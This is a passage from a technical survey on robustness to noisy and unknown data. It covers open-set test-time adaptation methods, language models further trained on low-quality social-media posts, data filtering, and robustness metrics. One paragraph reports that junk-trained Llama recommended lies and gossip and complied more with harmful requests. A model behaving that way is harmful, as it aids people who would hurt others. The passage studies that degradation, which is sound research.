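3. Images with $\pi \ge 0.5$ form the presumed known group $K$, and the others form the presumed unknown group $U$.
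4. The update lowers the entropy of the predictions for $K$ and raises it for $U$.

The loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{x\in K}H(p_x)-\frac{\lambda_1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}H(p_x)-\lambda_2H(\bar p),$$

where $p_x$ is the prediction for image $x$, $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The last term discourages the model from putting every image in the same class. The middle term teaches the model to be unsure about deer, much as the confidence loss did with web images.

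A variant called UniEnt+ replaces the hard split with weights, $\pi$ for minimising each image's entropy and $1-\pi$ for maximising it. With $\lambda_1=1$, a foggy cyclist with $\pi=0.4$ gets a net weight of $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, so its entropy is still wrongly maximised, but only a fifth as strongly as for an image with $\pi=0$.

Gao and colleagues also tested what happens if the model simply ignores the presumed unknowns. The stream was half corrupted CIFAR images and half house numbers with the same corruptions, and the model adapted through all 15 corruptions without a reset:

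| Use of the presumed unknowns | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise entropy, as for all images (TENT) | 79.4 | 0.65 | 54.7 | 0.65 |
| Leave them out | 85.0 | 0.82 | 59.3 | 0.86 |
| Maximise entropy (UniEnt) | 84.3 | 0.92 | 59.1 | 0.89 |

All of the gain in accuracy came from leaving the unknowns out. Maximising their entropy improved detection further but slightly lowered accuracy. The same happened when Gao and colleagues built UniEnt on two other methods, EATA and OSTTA. In all six comparisons, maximisation raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.14 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Training on unknown data is therefore worthwhile if the system has to reject unknowns, but there is no sign that it helps with the known classes.

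On Tiny-ImageNet-C, UniEnt reached 37.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.64. Recalculating the batch statistics without any training gave 37.0% and 0.61, so UniEnt's large lead over TENT on this dataset came mostly from TENT making the model worse.

### What a false rejection costs

The accuracies above count the model's best guess for every known image, even if a deployed system would have rejected that image. Li and Shelhamer also scored the methods with a rejection threshold, which they set to give the best average of the last two columns:

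| Method | Known images correct, no rejection (%) | Known images correct, with rejection (%) | Unknown images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 85.3 | 70.2 | 59.8 |
| SoTTA | 86.2 | 73.0 | 44.0 |
| UniEnt | 84.7 | 65.2 | 89.5 |

UniEnt rejected most of the house numbers, but also nearly a quarter of the known images that it would have classified correctly.

Those rejections affect only the answers. A false rejection during the update can do more harm, because UniEnt then trains the model on the image with the wrong loss. Suppose a batch has 80 known images and 20 unknown ones, and the filter catches every unknown but wrongly rejects 25% of the known images. The maximisation group then contains $80\times0.25=20$ known images and 20 unknown ones. Half of the group is ordinary trucks and cyclists, and the update trains the model to make less confident predictions on them.

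A filter that only discards images would have lost 20 training examples and kept 60. UniEnt also averages the loss within each group. With $\lambda_1=1$, each of the 40 presumed unknowns has a weight of 1/40, and each of the 60 accepted images 1/60. A wrongly rejected truck therefore has one and a half times the weight of an accepted one, and it pushes the model in the wrong direction.

The damage depends heavily on how common unknowns are. With the same filter:

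| Known images | Unknown images | Known images wrongly rejected | Known share of the maximisation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 20% |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 95 | 5 | 23.75 | 83% |

Most experiments use the proportions in the first row, which favour entropy maximisation the most. Images from a real road would include far fewer unknowns. Gao and colleagues tested as few as one unknown for every five known images, and UniEnt's combined score for classification and detection barely changed. But if a stream had no unknowns, a method that always fits two curves would probably still split the images into two groups, as the detector in AdaND did before Cao and colleagues added artificial noise for it to reject.

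### A second filter to check the first

Real false rejection rates can be much higher than 25%. Lee, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction*, tracked UniEnt's filter on CIFAR-100-C, with corrupted pictures of textures as the unknowns. More than half of the known images scored below the unknowns, and UniEnt maximised the entropy of its predictions on those known images. The filter relies on the source model, which has never adapted to fog or blur, so it scores foggy trucks as unfamiliar too.

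UniEnt still classified 57.0% of the known images correctly, compared with 53.3% for the source model. But batch statistics alone had reached 57.2% in Gao and colleagues' test with house numbers, so the training step may not have improved accuracy.

Lee and colleagues tried filtering with the adapting model, which has adjusted to the fog. It filtered well for the first 300 batches, or three corruptions, and then got much worse. If the model has low confidence on a truck, the update lowers that confidence further, which makes the model more likely to reject the next truck. A slowly changing average of the adapting model was more stable but lagged behind when the corruption changed.

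Their fix, primary-auxiliary filtering, uses both models. Each model counts as confident about an image if the entropy of its prediction is below $0.4\ln C$ for $C$ classes (1.84 for 100 classes).

| Adapting model | Slow average | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Confident | Minimises entropy, with a high weight |
| Confident | Unsure | Minimises entropy, with a low weight |
| Unsure | Confident | Leaves the image out |
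| Unsure | Unsure | Maximises entropy |

The third row brings back plain rejection for doubtful cases, where it seems to be the safest choice. For the final answer, the method also combines the predictions of the adapting model, the slow average and the untouched source model, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. Lee and colleagues added the parts one at a time on CIFAR-100-C with house numbers:

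| Version | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No filter (TENT) | 20.8 | 0.68 |
| Adapting model as filter | 26.3 | 0.83 |
| Slow average as filter | 55.8 | 0.97 |
| Both filters | 58.3 | 0.98 |
| Both filters and combined prediction | 62.6 | 0.98 |

The gain over TENT isn't a reliable measure, because Gao and colleagues measured 54.7% for TENT with the same kind of network, data and batch size. UniEnt is a better comparison, since both papers report about 59% for it. Against UniEnt, the two filters improved detection a lot (AUROC 0.89) but not accuracy. The whole lead in accuracy came from combining the predictions.

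With textures as the unknowns, the full method reached 62.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95, while UniEnt had an AUROC of 0.74. On ImageNet-C with textures, the full method reached 48.0% and 0.83. STAMP, an earlier method that trains only on a memory of reliable images and never maximises entropy, came close with 47.5% and 0.81. On CIFAR-100-C with textures, however, STAMP's AUROC was 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

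### Why confidence spreads to unknown images

Even a better filter can't fully separate known from unknown images if the two groups overlap. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave simple detectors the best possible threshold, which they found using the true labels. The best detector correctly identified images as known or unknown 76% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, 71% on CIFAR-100-C, 61% on Tiny-ImageNet-C and 67% on ImageNet-C. Some known images will therefore always get the loss meant for unknown ones, and vice versa.

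Zhao and colleagues also explain why lowering entropy on known images makes the model more confident about unknown ones. The network's raw output for class $y$, before conversion to a probability, is

$$z_y=\lVert w_y\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta_y.$$

Here $a$ is the image's feature vector, $w_y$ is the final-layer weight vector for class $y$, and $\theta_y$ is the angle between them. Adaptation leaves $w_y$ fixed. The model can become more confident either by turning $a$ towards the weight vector of the right class, which reduces $\theta_y$, or by making $a$ longer, which multiplies every output by the same number.

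If a model's outputs for an image are 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83. Doubling the length of the features gives outputs of 4, 2 and 0, probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and an entropy of 0.44. This nearly halves the entropy loss, although the features point in the same direction and the model has learned nothing about which class is right.

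TENT and UniEnt change normalisation parameters shared by all images, so lengthening the features of trucks usually lengthens those of deer too. Zhao and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10-C. The features of all inputs grew steadily longer during entropy minimisation, even though it was applied only to the images presumed to be known. Without adaptation, feature lengths stayed stable.

Their method, ROSETTA, keeps entropy minimisation for presumed known images but adds a loss for the angle:

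$$L_{\text{ang}}=1-\cos(a,\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is a running average of the features of the predicted class. For presumed unknowns, it replaces entropy maximisation with a loss that shortens the features. These are the results with TENT as the base:

| Losses | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation on presumed known images | 85.0 | 0.82 | 59.3 | 0.86 |
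| With the angle loss | 85.7 | 0.86 | 60.9 | 0.86 |
| With the angle and length losses | 84.3 | 0.94 | 59.2 | 0.92 |

The angle loss improved accuracy without worsening detection. The length loss then improved detection but lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 1.7 points, so ROSETTA reduces the trade-off between accuracy and detection but doesn't remove it. ROSETTA's lead over UniEnt was small on CIFAR-10-C, where UniEnt had the same accuracy and an AUROC of 0.92.

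The paper also tests the methods on real driving images, where a model trained in good weather labels every pixel of scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The large gains seen with house numbers did not appear in this test. ROSETTA improved on TENT by at most 0.25 points, and UniEnt was no better than TENT in any of the four conditions.

### Prototypes and a second kind of uncertainty

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, add more information to the filter. Their method, UAPA, combines UniEnt's kind of similarity score with an uncertainty score based on the network's raw outputs $h_c$:

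$$U=\frac{C}{\sum_c\big(1+\ln(1+e^{h_c})\big)}.$$

This score can separate images that have identical class probabilities. For example, outputs of (5, 1, 1) and (3, −1, −1) both give the first class a probability of 0.96, but $U$ is 0.28 for the first image and 0.45 for the second. The second image counts as more uncertain because its outputs are lower overall.

UAPA keeps UniEnt's two entropy losses. It also stores features of presumed known images, uses them to update a prototype for each class every ten batches, pulls known images towards their prototype and pushes presumed unknowns away from the nearest one. In the next table, the last column shows how many unknowns get through at a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images:

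| Method and data | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Unknowns let through (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEnt, CIFAR-10-C | 84.3 | 0.92 | 37.3 |
| UAPA, CIFAR-10-C | 84.5 | 0.96 | 13.6 |
| UniEnt, CIFAR-100-C | 59.0 | 0.88 | 57.2 |
| UAPA, CIFAR-100-C | 60.1 | 0.93 | 27.6 |

Most of this gain seems to come from the prototypes. When Hu and colleagues put UniEnt's filter into UAPA, AUROC fell by no more than 0.01. They also reran ROSETTA and got an AUROC of 0.85 on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 0.94 in its paper. They used batches of 100 instead of 200, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap still suggests that small differences between these methods are weak evidence that one is better. UAPA's results come from a single random seed.

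UAPA's hardest test matters more for the deer. It split the CIFAR classes into 80% known and 20% unknown, so the unknown images were the same kind of photograph as the known ones. UAPA's AUROC was only 0.64, and 88% of the unknowns passed the same kind of threshold. UniEnt and plain batch statistics both scored 0.62. Most of the progress since UniEnt may therefore be on unknowns like house numbers, which are easy to tell from animals and vehicles even in fog.

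### Asking for labels under a budget

A person can distinguish a deer from a blurred cyclist when the scores are inconclusive, but it is hard to decide which of thousands of images to show them. *WISE-ATTA* first selects batches with unusually many confident predictions, on the theory that the model can make good use of a correction then. Within each selected batch, it picks the image whose prediction has moved furthest from that of a slowly changing copy of the model.

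With one label per batch of 64, its average error on ImageNet-C was 53.3%, compared with 56.9% for the best method without labels and 70.9% for TENT. Even one label for every 320 images lowered a vision transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1% on ImageNet-K, another altered version of ImageNet.

Every image in those tests belonged to a known class. The rule might work badly for discovering deer, because a batch full of deer would probably have few confident predictions and so trigger no questions. The more common rule is to ask about the least confident predictions. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) notes that this uses too many questions on unknown classes when the aim is to learn the known ones. It also finds that labelled unknowns can still improve the model's ability to tell known classes apart, although its experiments select training data in advance instead of adapting a deployed model.

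Some systems ask about unknowns in order to learn new classes. In *Segmentation Assisted Incremental Test Time Adaptation in an Open World*, Sreenivas and Biswas (2025) gave CLIP a stream of images in unfamiliar styles, with one unknown class for every four known ones. The system could ask ten questions per 1,000 images. If the answer was a new class, the system added its name to CLIP's list of classes, and CLIP could recognise later examples without any training.

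They scored the result by the harmonic mean of accuracy on the original and the new classes, which is low if either is low. On paintings, with CLIP otherwise unchanged, asking about random images scored 32.5, and asking about low-confidence images scored 70.6. Their own rule, SegAssist, also requires that CLIP label more than 95% of the image's pixels as background instead of as one of its five likeliest classes. It scored 71.2, so nearly all of the benefit came from the simple confidence rule. The budget mattered much more:

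| Questions per 1,000 images | Paintings | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1 | 52.6 |
| 10 | 71.2 | 64.1 |
| 15 | 76.0 | 69.0 |

One answer can be enough here because CLIP has already learned to match many words with images. The word "deer" is useful to a model trained on captioned photographs of deer, but a model without that knowledge would also need examples.

Delayed labels are also a problem. *WISE-ATTA* reports that methods of its kind get sharply worse when labels arrive late, because the model has changed since the labels were requested. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes this delay in its test. The model must make a prediction for an image before requesting its label, and the label can only help with images that arrive after the delay. The method keeps the model frozen and stores the labels in a memory, then adjusts the prediction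 for a new image if similar stored images agree on a label. Because the model's parameters don't change, a late label can't cause an outdated update.

Even a 1% budget would mean 1,080 questions an hour for a camera recording 30 frames a second, so a car would have to discard most near-identical frames before choosing which of the rest to ask about.

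## Language models trained further on low-quality text

Large language models can also learn from streams of data. After the main training run, a developer may keep training the model on newer or more specialised text, which researchers call continual pre-training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so the text needs no labels.

Low-quality text is a different problem from random noise or unknown classes. A clickbait post is readable, uses ordinary words and resembles much of the web text the model has already seen, so an OOD detector is unlikely to flag it. Every token is a training target, so a model that trains on shallow posts learns to write them.

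In the main experiment, training on short, popular social-media posts made models worse at reasoning and at using long documents. But training on clean web text also harmed reasoning, more than half as much as the posts did, and the posts' short length seems to cause most of the damage on long documents. Studies of models trained from scratch also suggest that strict filtering can discard useful text.

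### Two definitions of junk

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) built training sets from a million public Twitter posts collected in 2010. (The title borrows a slang term for what trivial online content supposedly does to people.) They sorted the posts in two ways:

| Criterion | Junk | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Under 30 tokens, with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes | Over 100 tokens, with at most 500 |
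| Judged quality | A language model, GPT-4o-mini, calls it junk, for example because it is sensational or superficial | GPT-4o-mini calls it high-quality, for example because it is accurate or thoughtful |

GPT-4o-mini's labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

Each set had 1.22 million tokens. Xing and colleagues trained four models on mixtures of junk and control posts, with three passes through the text. They then trained each model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, so that a model wouldn't fail the tests just because it had stopped following instructions. The baseline models had the same instruction training but weren't trained on the posts.

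These scores are for Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The reasoning test is ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions for which the model is told to think step by step. The long-context test is RULER, in which the model has to find or combine facts in a text of about 4,000 tokens.

| Share of junk | Engagement: reasoning (%) | Long context (%) | Judged quality: reasoning (%) | Long context (%) |
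|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

(The paper's summary gives 74.9% for reasoning after engagement-control text, but most of its detailed comparisons use 72.1%.)

Scores fell as the share of junk rose under the engagement criterion. Under the quality criterion, they barely fell until all of the text was junk, and Pawlak and colleagues found a similar pattern with corrupted images.

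Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models. Here each cell gives the score after control text and then after junk, by the engagement criterion:

| Model | Reasoning (%) | Long context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 |

Results worsened in every case, but a typical loss in reasoning is closer to 5 points than 15. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge when it wasn't asked to reason step by step. Xing and colleagues compared this model only with the original, so further training on text of any quality may explain part of the drop.

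The paper's most striking claims, about safety and personality, are weaker. Texas A&M's *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026) describes a model that declined to explain how to tarnish somebody's reputation before junk training, and recommended lies and gossip afterward. When junk was defined by engagement, Llama's risk score (out of 100) on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 68.0 after training on control text and 88.8 after junk. When junk was defined by quality, the scores were 83.8 and 84.4, so the posts classed as good did almost as much harm as the junk. Llama's "psychopathy" score on a personality questionnaire rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after the engagement-based control text and to 75.7 after the engagement-based junk, but no other model scored above 13 after that junk.

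### What else could explain the damage

Showing that low quality is the cause requires junk and control texts that differ in little else. The engagement sets differ in length by design, and the quality sets also differ in length because GPT-4o-mini tended to rate longer posts more highly.

The junk and control models must also receive the same number of updates. A set of 1.22 million tokens contains at least 40,000 junk posts but at most about 12,000 control posts. If each post were a separate training example, the junk model would receive more than three times as many updates. Xing and colleagues say they matched the training operations as well as the token counts, which should rule out this difference.

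They also ran several other controls on Llama 3 8B:

| Text for further training | Reasoning (%) | Long context (%) | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts without high engagement (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4, a collection of cleaned web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short posts, whatever their popularity | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
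| Popular posts, whatever their length | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Ordinary forgetting explains part of the loss, since training on C4 also lowered reasoning, by 10.6 points compared with 20.0 for junk. The larger drop is evidence that junk does additional harm. It is better evidence than Xing and colleagues' argument that forgetting isn't the cause because the damage appears after a single pass through the posts, since a model can forget a lot in one pass.

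The size of the updates matters even more than the choice of text. With a learning rate ten times higher, the long-context score fell to 40.3% after control text and 11.6% after junk. With a rate ten times lower, the scores were 91.9% and 87.6%, but the model also learned much less from the posts.

Short length seems to explain most of the long-context loss. Training on short posts alone lowered long-context performance by 20.7 points, compared with 22.9 for posts that were both short and popular. A model that trains on posts of under 30 tokens gets little practice in using information from thousands of tokens earlier. Short length may also explain why random posts did so much damage, since about half of all the posts are short and only 1.3% are over 100 tokens.

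Length explains less of the reasoning loss. The model scored 54.1% after training on popular posts of any length, compared with 70.7% after training on posts with no engagement. Popularity wasn't strongly correlated with length, so something else about the popular posts probably did harm. Popularity wasn't strongly correlated with judged quality either, so a filter that judges the writing would let many popular posts through. Xing and colleagues found more anger and negative sentiment in the short, popular posts than in the control posts, but didn't test whether this caused the damage. Only 2.8% of posts passed the popularity threshold, and these may also come from a narrow group of accounts.

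**A changed answer style** is close to the mechanism that Xing and colleagues propose, which they call thought-skipping. They classified the model's wrong answers on the step-by-step test:

| Training text | Wrong answers | With no reasoning at all | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short posts | 402 | About 120 | About 282 |
| Short, popular posts | 501 | About 375 | About 126 |

The junk model often gave an answer without writing out its reasoning. When the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, the junk model trailed the control by 4.6 points on the same questions, compared with 14.9 points when it did. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but this suggests that much of the damage is to the habit of writing out the reasoning. The 4.6-point gap is harder to explain as a change of style.

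Before instruction training, the model trained on junk text scored 51 points below the control on the long-context test. Instruction training on 5,000 examples reduced the gap to 19 points, so much of the original gap was a failure to follow instructions. The gap on ARC-Challenge didn't shrink.

**Missing vocabulary** is another possible cause of forgetting. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trace forgetting in continual pre-training to tokens that the new text doesn't contain. The model's final layer has a list of weights for every token, and training changes these lists even for absent tokens. The optimiser Adam makes each step roughly

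$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose an absent token has a tiny but steady gradient of $10^{-7}$. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the step is 0.91 times the learning rate, nearly as large as for a token with a strong gradient. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, it is only 0.01 times the learning rate.

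Han and colleagues made the update robust without discarding any data, by raising $\epsilon$ for the final layer alone. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in all seven stable configurations they tested, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, and the models still learned the new text at least as well.

Missing vocabulary probably doesn't explain why junk was worse than control text. The ratios that Xing and colleagues report imply that the junk set contained about 43,000 different tokens and the control set about 40,000, out of about 128,000 in Llama 3's vocabulary. Both sets therefore left out most of the vocabulary, which could have contributed to the damage that both caused.

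The experiment is good evidence that this kind of text can harm a model, but not that low quality is the main reason. The most useful next test would compare posts of different judged quality but equal length and popularity. The Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper in 2026, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by December of that year.

### Can clean text repair the model?

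Xing and colleagues tried to repair the junk-trained Llama 3 8B with up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 and up to 1.2 million tokens of the control posts. Instruction examples worked best, but even the best repaired models recovered only about 3 of the 20 points lost on reasoning, which left them 17.3 points below the baseline, and about 14 of the 23 points lost on long contexts, which left them 9 points below it.

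Their conclusion that the damage is deeply internalised seems too strong. The amounts of clean text were tiny by pre-training standards, and general instruction examples may do little to restore step-by-step reasoning. Only part of the gap is due to junk, since the control model also scored 5 points below the baseline on reasoning.

In another test, the damaged model revised its answers after receiving criticism. Six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini reduced thought-skipping to about the baseline rate, while the model's own criticism increased its error rate. The model could still write out its reasoning when told what was missing, but GPT-4o-mini also pointed out mistakes in facts and logic, so this improvement doesn't show that the underlying ability was intact.

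Preventing forgetting may be easier than reversing it. When Han and colleagues edited the changed weights after training, they recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten, far less than they preserved by changing the optimiser during training.

### When no filter is the best filter

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that unfiltered web text can eventually produce a better model than strictly filtered text. They took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and applied five standard filters. The loosest kept 50.4% of the text and the strictest 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes from scratch on each version, some for many passes, and measured how well the models predicted three cleaner collections of text.

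Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filters. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters, however long it trained. A larger model can presumably learn the patterns in bad text without losing as much of its capacity for good text.

Mohri and colleagues also added obviously bad text, either random strings of letters or real web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the smallest model, but the damage shrank as models grew. With 330 million parameters and enough training, adding shuffled pages improved the results, except when shuffled tokens outnumbered normal ones eight to one. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together. Random strings, which a detector could easily spot, did little harm to larger models, whereas Xing and colleagues' readable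 posts did a lot.

The two experiments are compatible because Mohri and colleagues mixed good and bad text throughout training, while Xing and colleagues' worst case was a final round of only junk text. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, a 2025 analysis, also trained models from scratch and found that loss on clean text rose only slightly as the share of incorrect training data increased.

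The result also requires a lot of computing power. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection, not filtering might become the best choice at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 10 trillion parameters would reach that number after about 70 passes through the collection.

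With less computing power, strict filtering can still be better. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models did better after several passes through a small, high-quality selection than after one pass through a larger, less filtered mixture. Models trained on the selection were still improving after seven passes.

A quality filter can also reject good text because it looks ordinary. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied the common method of training a classifier to tell a trusted collection from general web text. An ideal classifier gives document $x$ the score

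$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where each $p$ is how likely the document is in that collection. Say one document has likelihoods of 0.02 in the trusted collection and 0.01 on the web, and another has 0.05 and 0.10 (the numbers are invented). The second is more typical of the trusted collection, but scores 0.33 against 0.67, because it is also common on the web.

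Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on school science questions. But with most of the trusted collections, filtering beyond a certain point made the models worse at predicting the trusted text itself, sometimes worse than models trained without a filter. Whether the filter had discarded useful text therefore depended on the test.

### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

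Filtering can also remove examples that a model needs in order to recognise bad text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters from scratch on C4 and posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points, so the total grew from 20 to 26 billion tokens. They trained each mixture twice.

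Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic by steering, which finds a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activations away from it as the model generates text. If that direction overlaps heavily with the directions for other concepts, the shift damages those too. They argue that training on a larger number of toxic examples helps toxicity develop a direction of its own.

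The first two score columns give the toxicity of the models' output on two sets of prompts, and the last gives their loss on ordinary text. Lower is better in all three:

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
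| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the toxic text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained on toxic text was less toxic than the clean one, at almost the same loss. This advantage did not hold in every comparison. The clean model with strong steering and the 10% model with medium steering had similar losses, but the 10% model was much better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts.

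The benefit also depends on the later training. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, 10% toxic text lowered the ToxiGen score from 38.9 to 27.5. With ordinary training on example answers, it lowered the score only from 39.3 to 37.6. The steered models became more toxic again when the 4chan share went above 10%.

Guo and colleagues' network also benefited from learning to recognise bad data, through its noise class. Li and colleagues compared their approach with an earlier method that keeps toxic text but adds a sentence labelling each passage as toxic or non-toxic. The earlier method lowered the ToxiGen score to 19.0 but left the other score at 30.1, close to the clean model's 31.2.

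These results don't show that a developer should add toxic posts to a later update. Li and colleagues trained their models on toxic posts alongside at least three times as much clean text, and needed a further step to suppress what the models had learned. Xing and colleagues used models that were already safety-trained, and training on even the control posts made them more likely to comply with harmful requests.

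## How robustness to noisy and unknown data is measured

Experiments on contaminated streams differ so much in design that their results are hard to compare. Even within one experiment, the choice of measure can change which method looks most robust. A test also needs a clean stream of the same length as a control, because some methods fail on long streams even without foreign data.

### How the tests differ

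These are the designs of eight experiments from the earlier sections:

| Test | Added data | Share | Arrival | Labels | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corruptions of relevant images | 7.5% | Mixed in | Correct | Accuracy | Same method, clean data |
| Faulty sensor | One corruption on a whole task | One task in six | Block | Correct | Accuracy on clean images | Same tasks, no fault |
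| BOWL | Noisy copies, foreign photographs | Up to 76% | With the new classes | On request | Accuracy on clean images | Learners that don't sort |
| Self-purified replay | Wrong labels | 20–60% | Mixed in | Wrong | Final accuracy | Random memory |
| Web images | Mostly unrelated photographs | About half | Mixed in | None | Accuracy, forgetting | Same method without them |
| SoTTA | Photographs, digits or random pixels | Usually 50% | Shuffled in | None | Accuracy on relevant images | Source model, clean stream |
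| UniEnt | House numbers | Usually 50% | Mixed in | None | Accuracy, AUROC | Other adaptation methods |
| Junk posts | Short, popular posts | 0–100% | Final round of training | Next token | Reasoning, long context | Control posts |

A loss of 10 points means something different in almost every row. The faulty-sensor test averages the loss over tasks, most of which had clean data. SoTTA's test measures it only on the relevant images, not on the static.

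The last column matters just as much. Comparing a method with its own clean run shows how much damage the contamination did, and comparing it with the source model shows whether adapting was worthwhile. Comparing it only with other methods shows neither, since they may all perform worse than the source model without adaptation.

### Three measures of the same result

Write $A_{\text{clean}}$ for a method's accuracy on the clean stream, $A_{\text{noisy}}$ for its accuracy on the relevant images in the contaminated stream, and $A_{\text{source}}$ for the accuracy of the source model. Besides $A_{\text{noisy}}$ itself, there are two natural measures, the drop and the margin:

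$$D=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{noisy}},\qquad M=A_{\text{noisy}}-A_{\text{source}}.$$

They are related by $M=(A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{source}})-D$, so the margin is what remains of the benefit of adaptation after the noise has done its damage. Here are all three for the CIFAR10-C streams of Gong and colleagues, in which half the images were random pixels:

| Method | Clean stream (%) | With random pixels (%) | Drop | Margin |
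|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 57.7 | 57.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LAME | 55.9 | 54.9 | 1.0 | −2.8 |
| RoTTA | 75.5 | 73.6 | 1.9 | +15.9 |
| SoTTA | 82.2 | 80.0 | 2.2 | +22.3 |
| SAR | 78.3 | 58.3 | 20.0 | +0.6 |
| CoTTA | 82.2 | 54.8 | 27.4 | −2.9 |
| TENT | 81.0 | 52.1 | 28.9 | −5.6 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 36.0 | 46.4 | −21.7 |

If robustness is measured only by the drop in accuracy, the source model without adaptation is the most robust, followed by LAME, which is less accurate than the source model with or without noise. RoTTA also appears slightly more robust than SoTTA, although SoTTA is 6.4 points more accurate after the drop.

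RoTTA's average drop in accuracy is smaller than SoTTA's only because of one corruption. On low-contrast images, RoTTA's accuracy was unusually poor in the clean stream (57.2%) and rose to 69.0% when random pixels were added. Without that corruption, RoTTA's average drop is 2.9 points and SoTTA's is 2.3. A method can therefore have a small drop because it did badly on the clean stream.

Accuracy on the clean stream doesn't predict accuracy on a noisy one either. CoTTA learns from a slowly averaged copy of itself and keeps restoring a few of its original weights. It matched SoTTA on the clean stream but scored 25 points lower when the stream included images of random pixels.

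Within one test, the margin ranks methods in the same order as accuracy, because it subtracts the same number from each. Unlike accuracy, it has a zero point, which shows that TENT's 52.1% is a failure. It also helps compare tests of different difficulty. With random pixels, SoTTA was about twice as accurate on CIFAR10-C as on ImageNet-C, but its margins were 22.3 points on CIFAR10-C, 25.4 on CIFAR100-C and 24.4 on ImageNet-C, so adapting was about equally useful on all three. However, a large margin is easy to get when the source model is poor.

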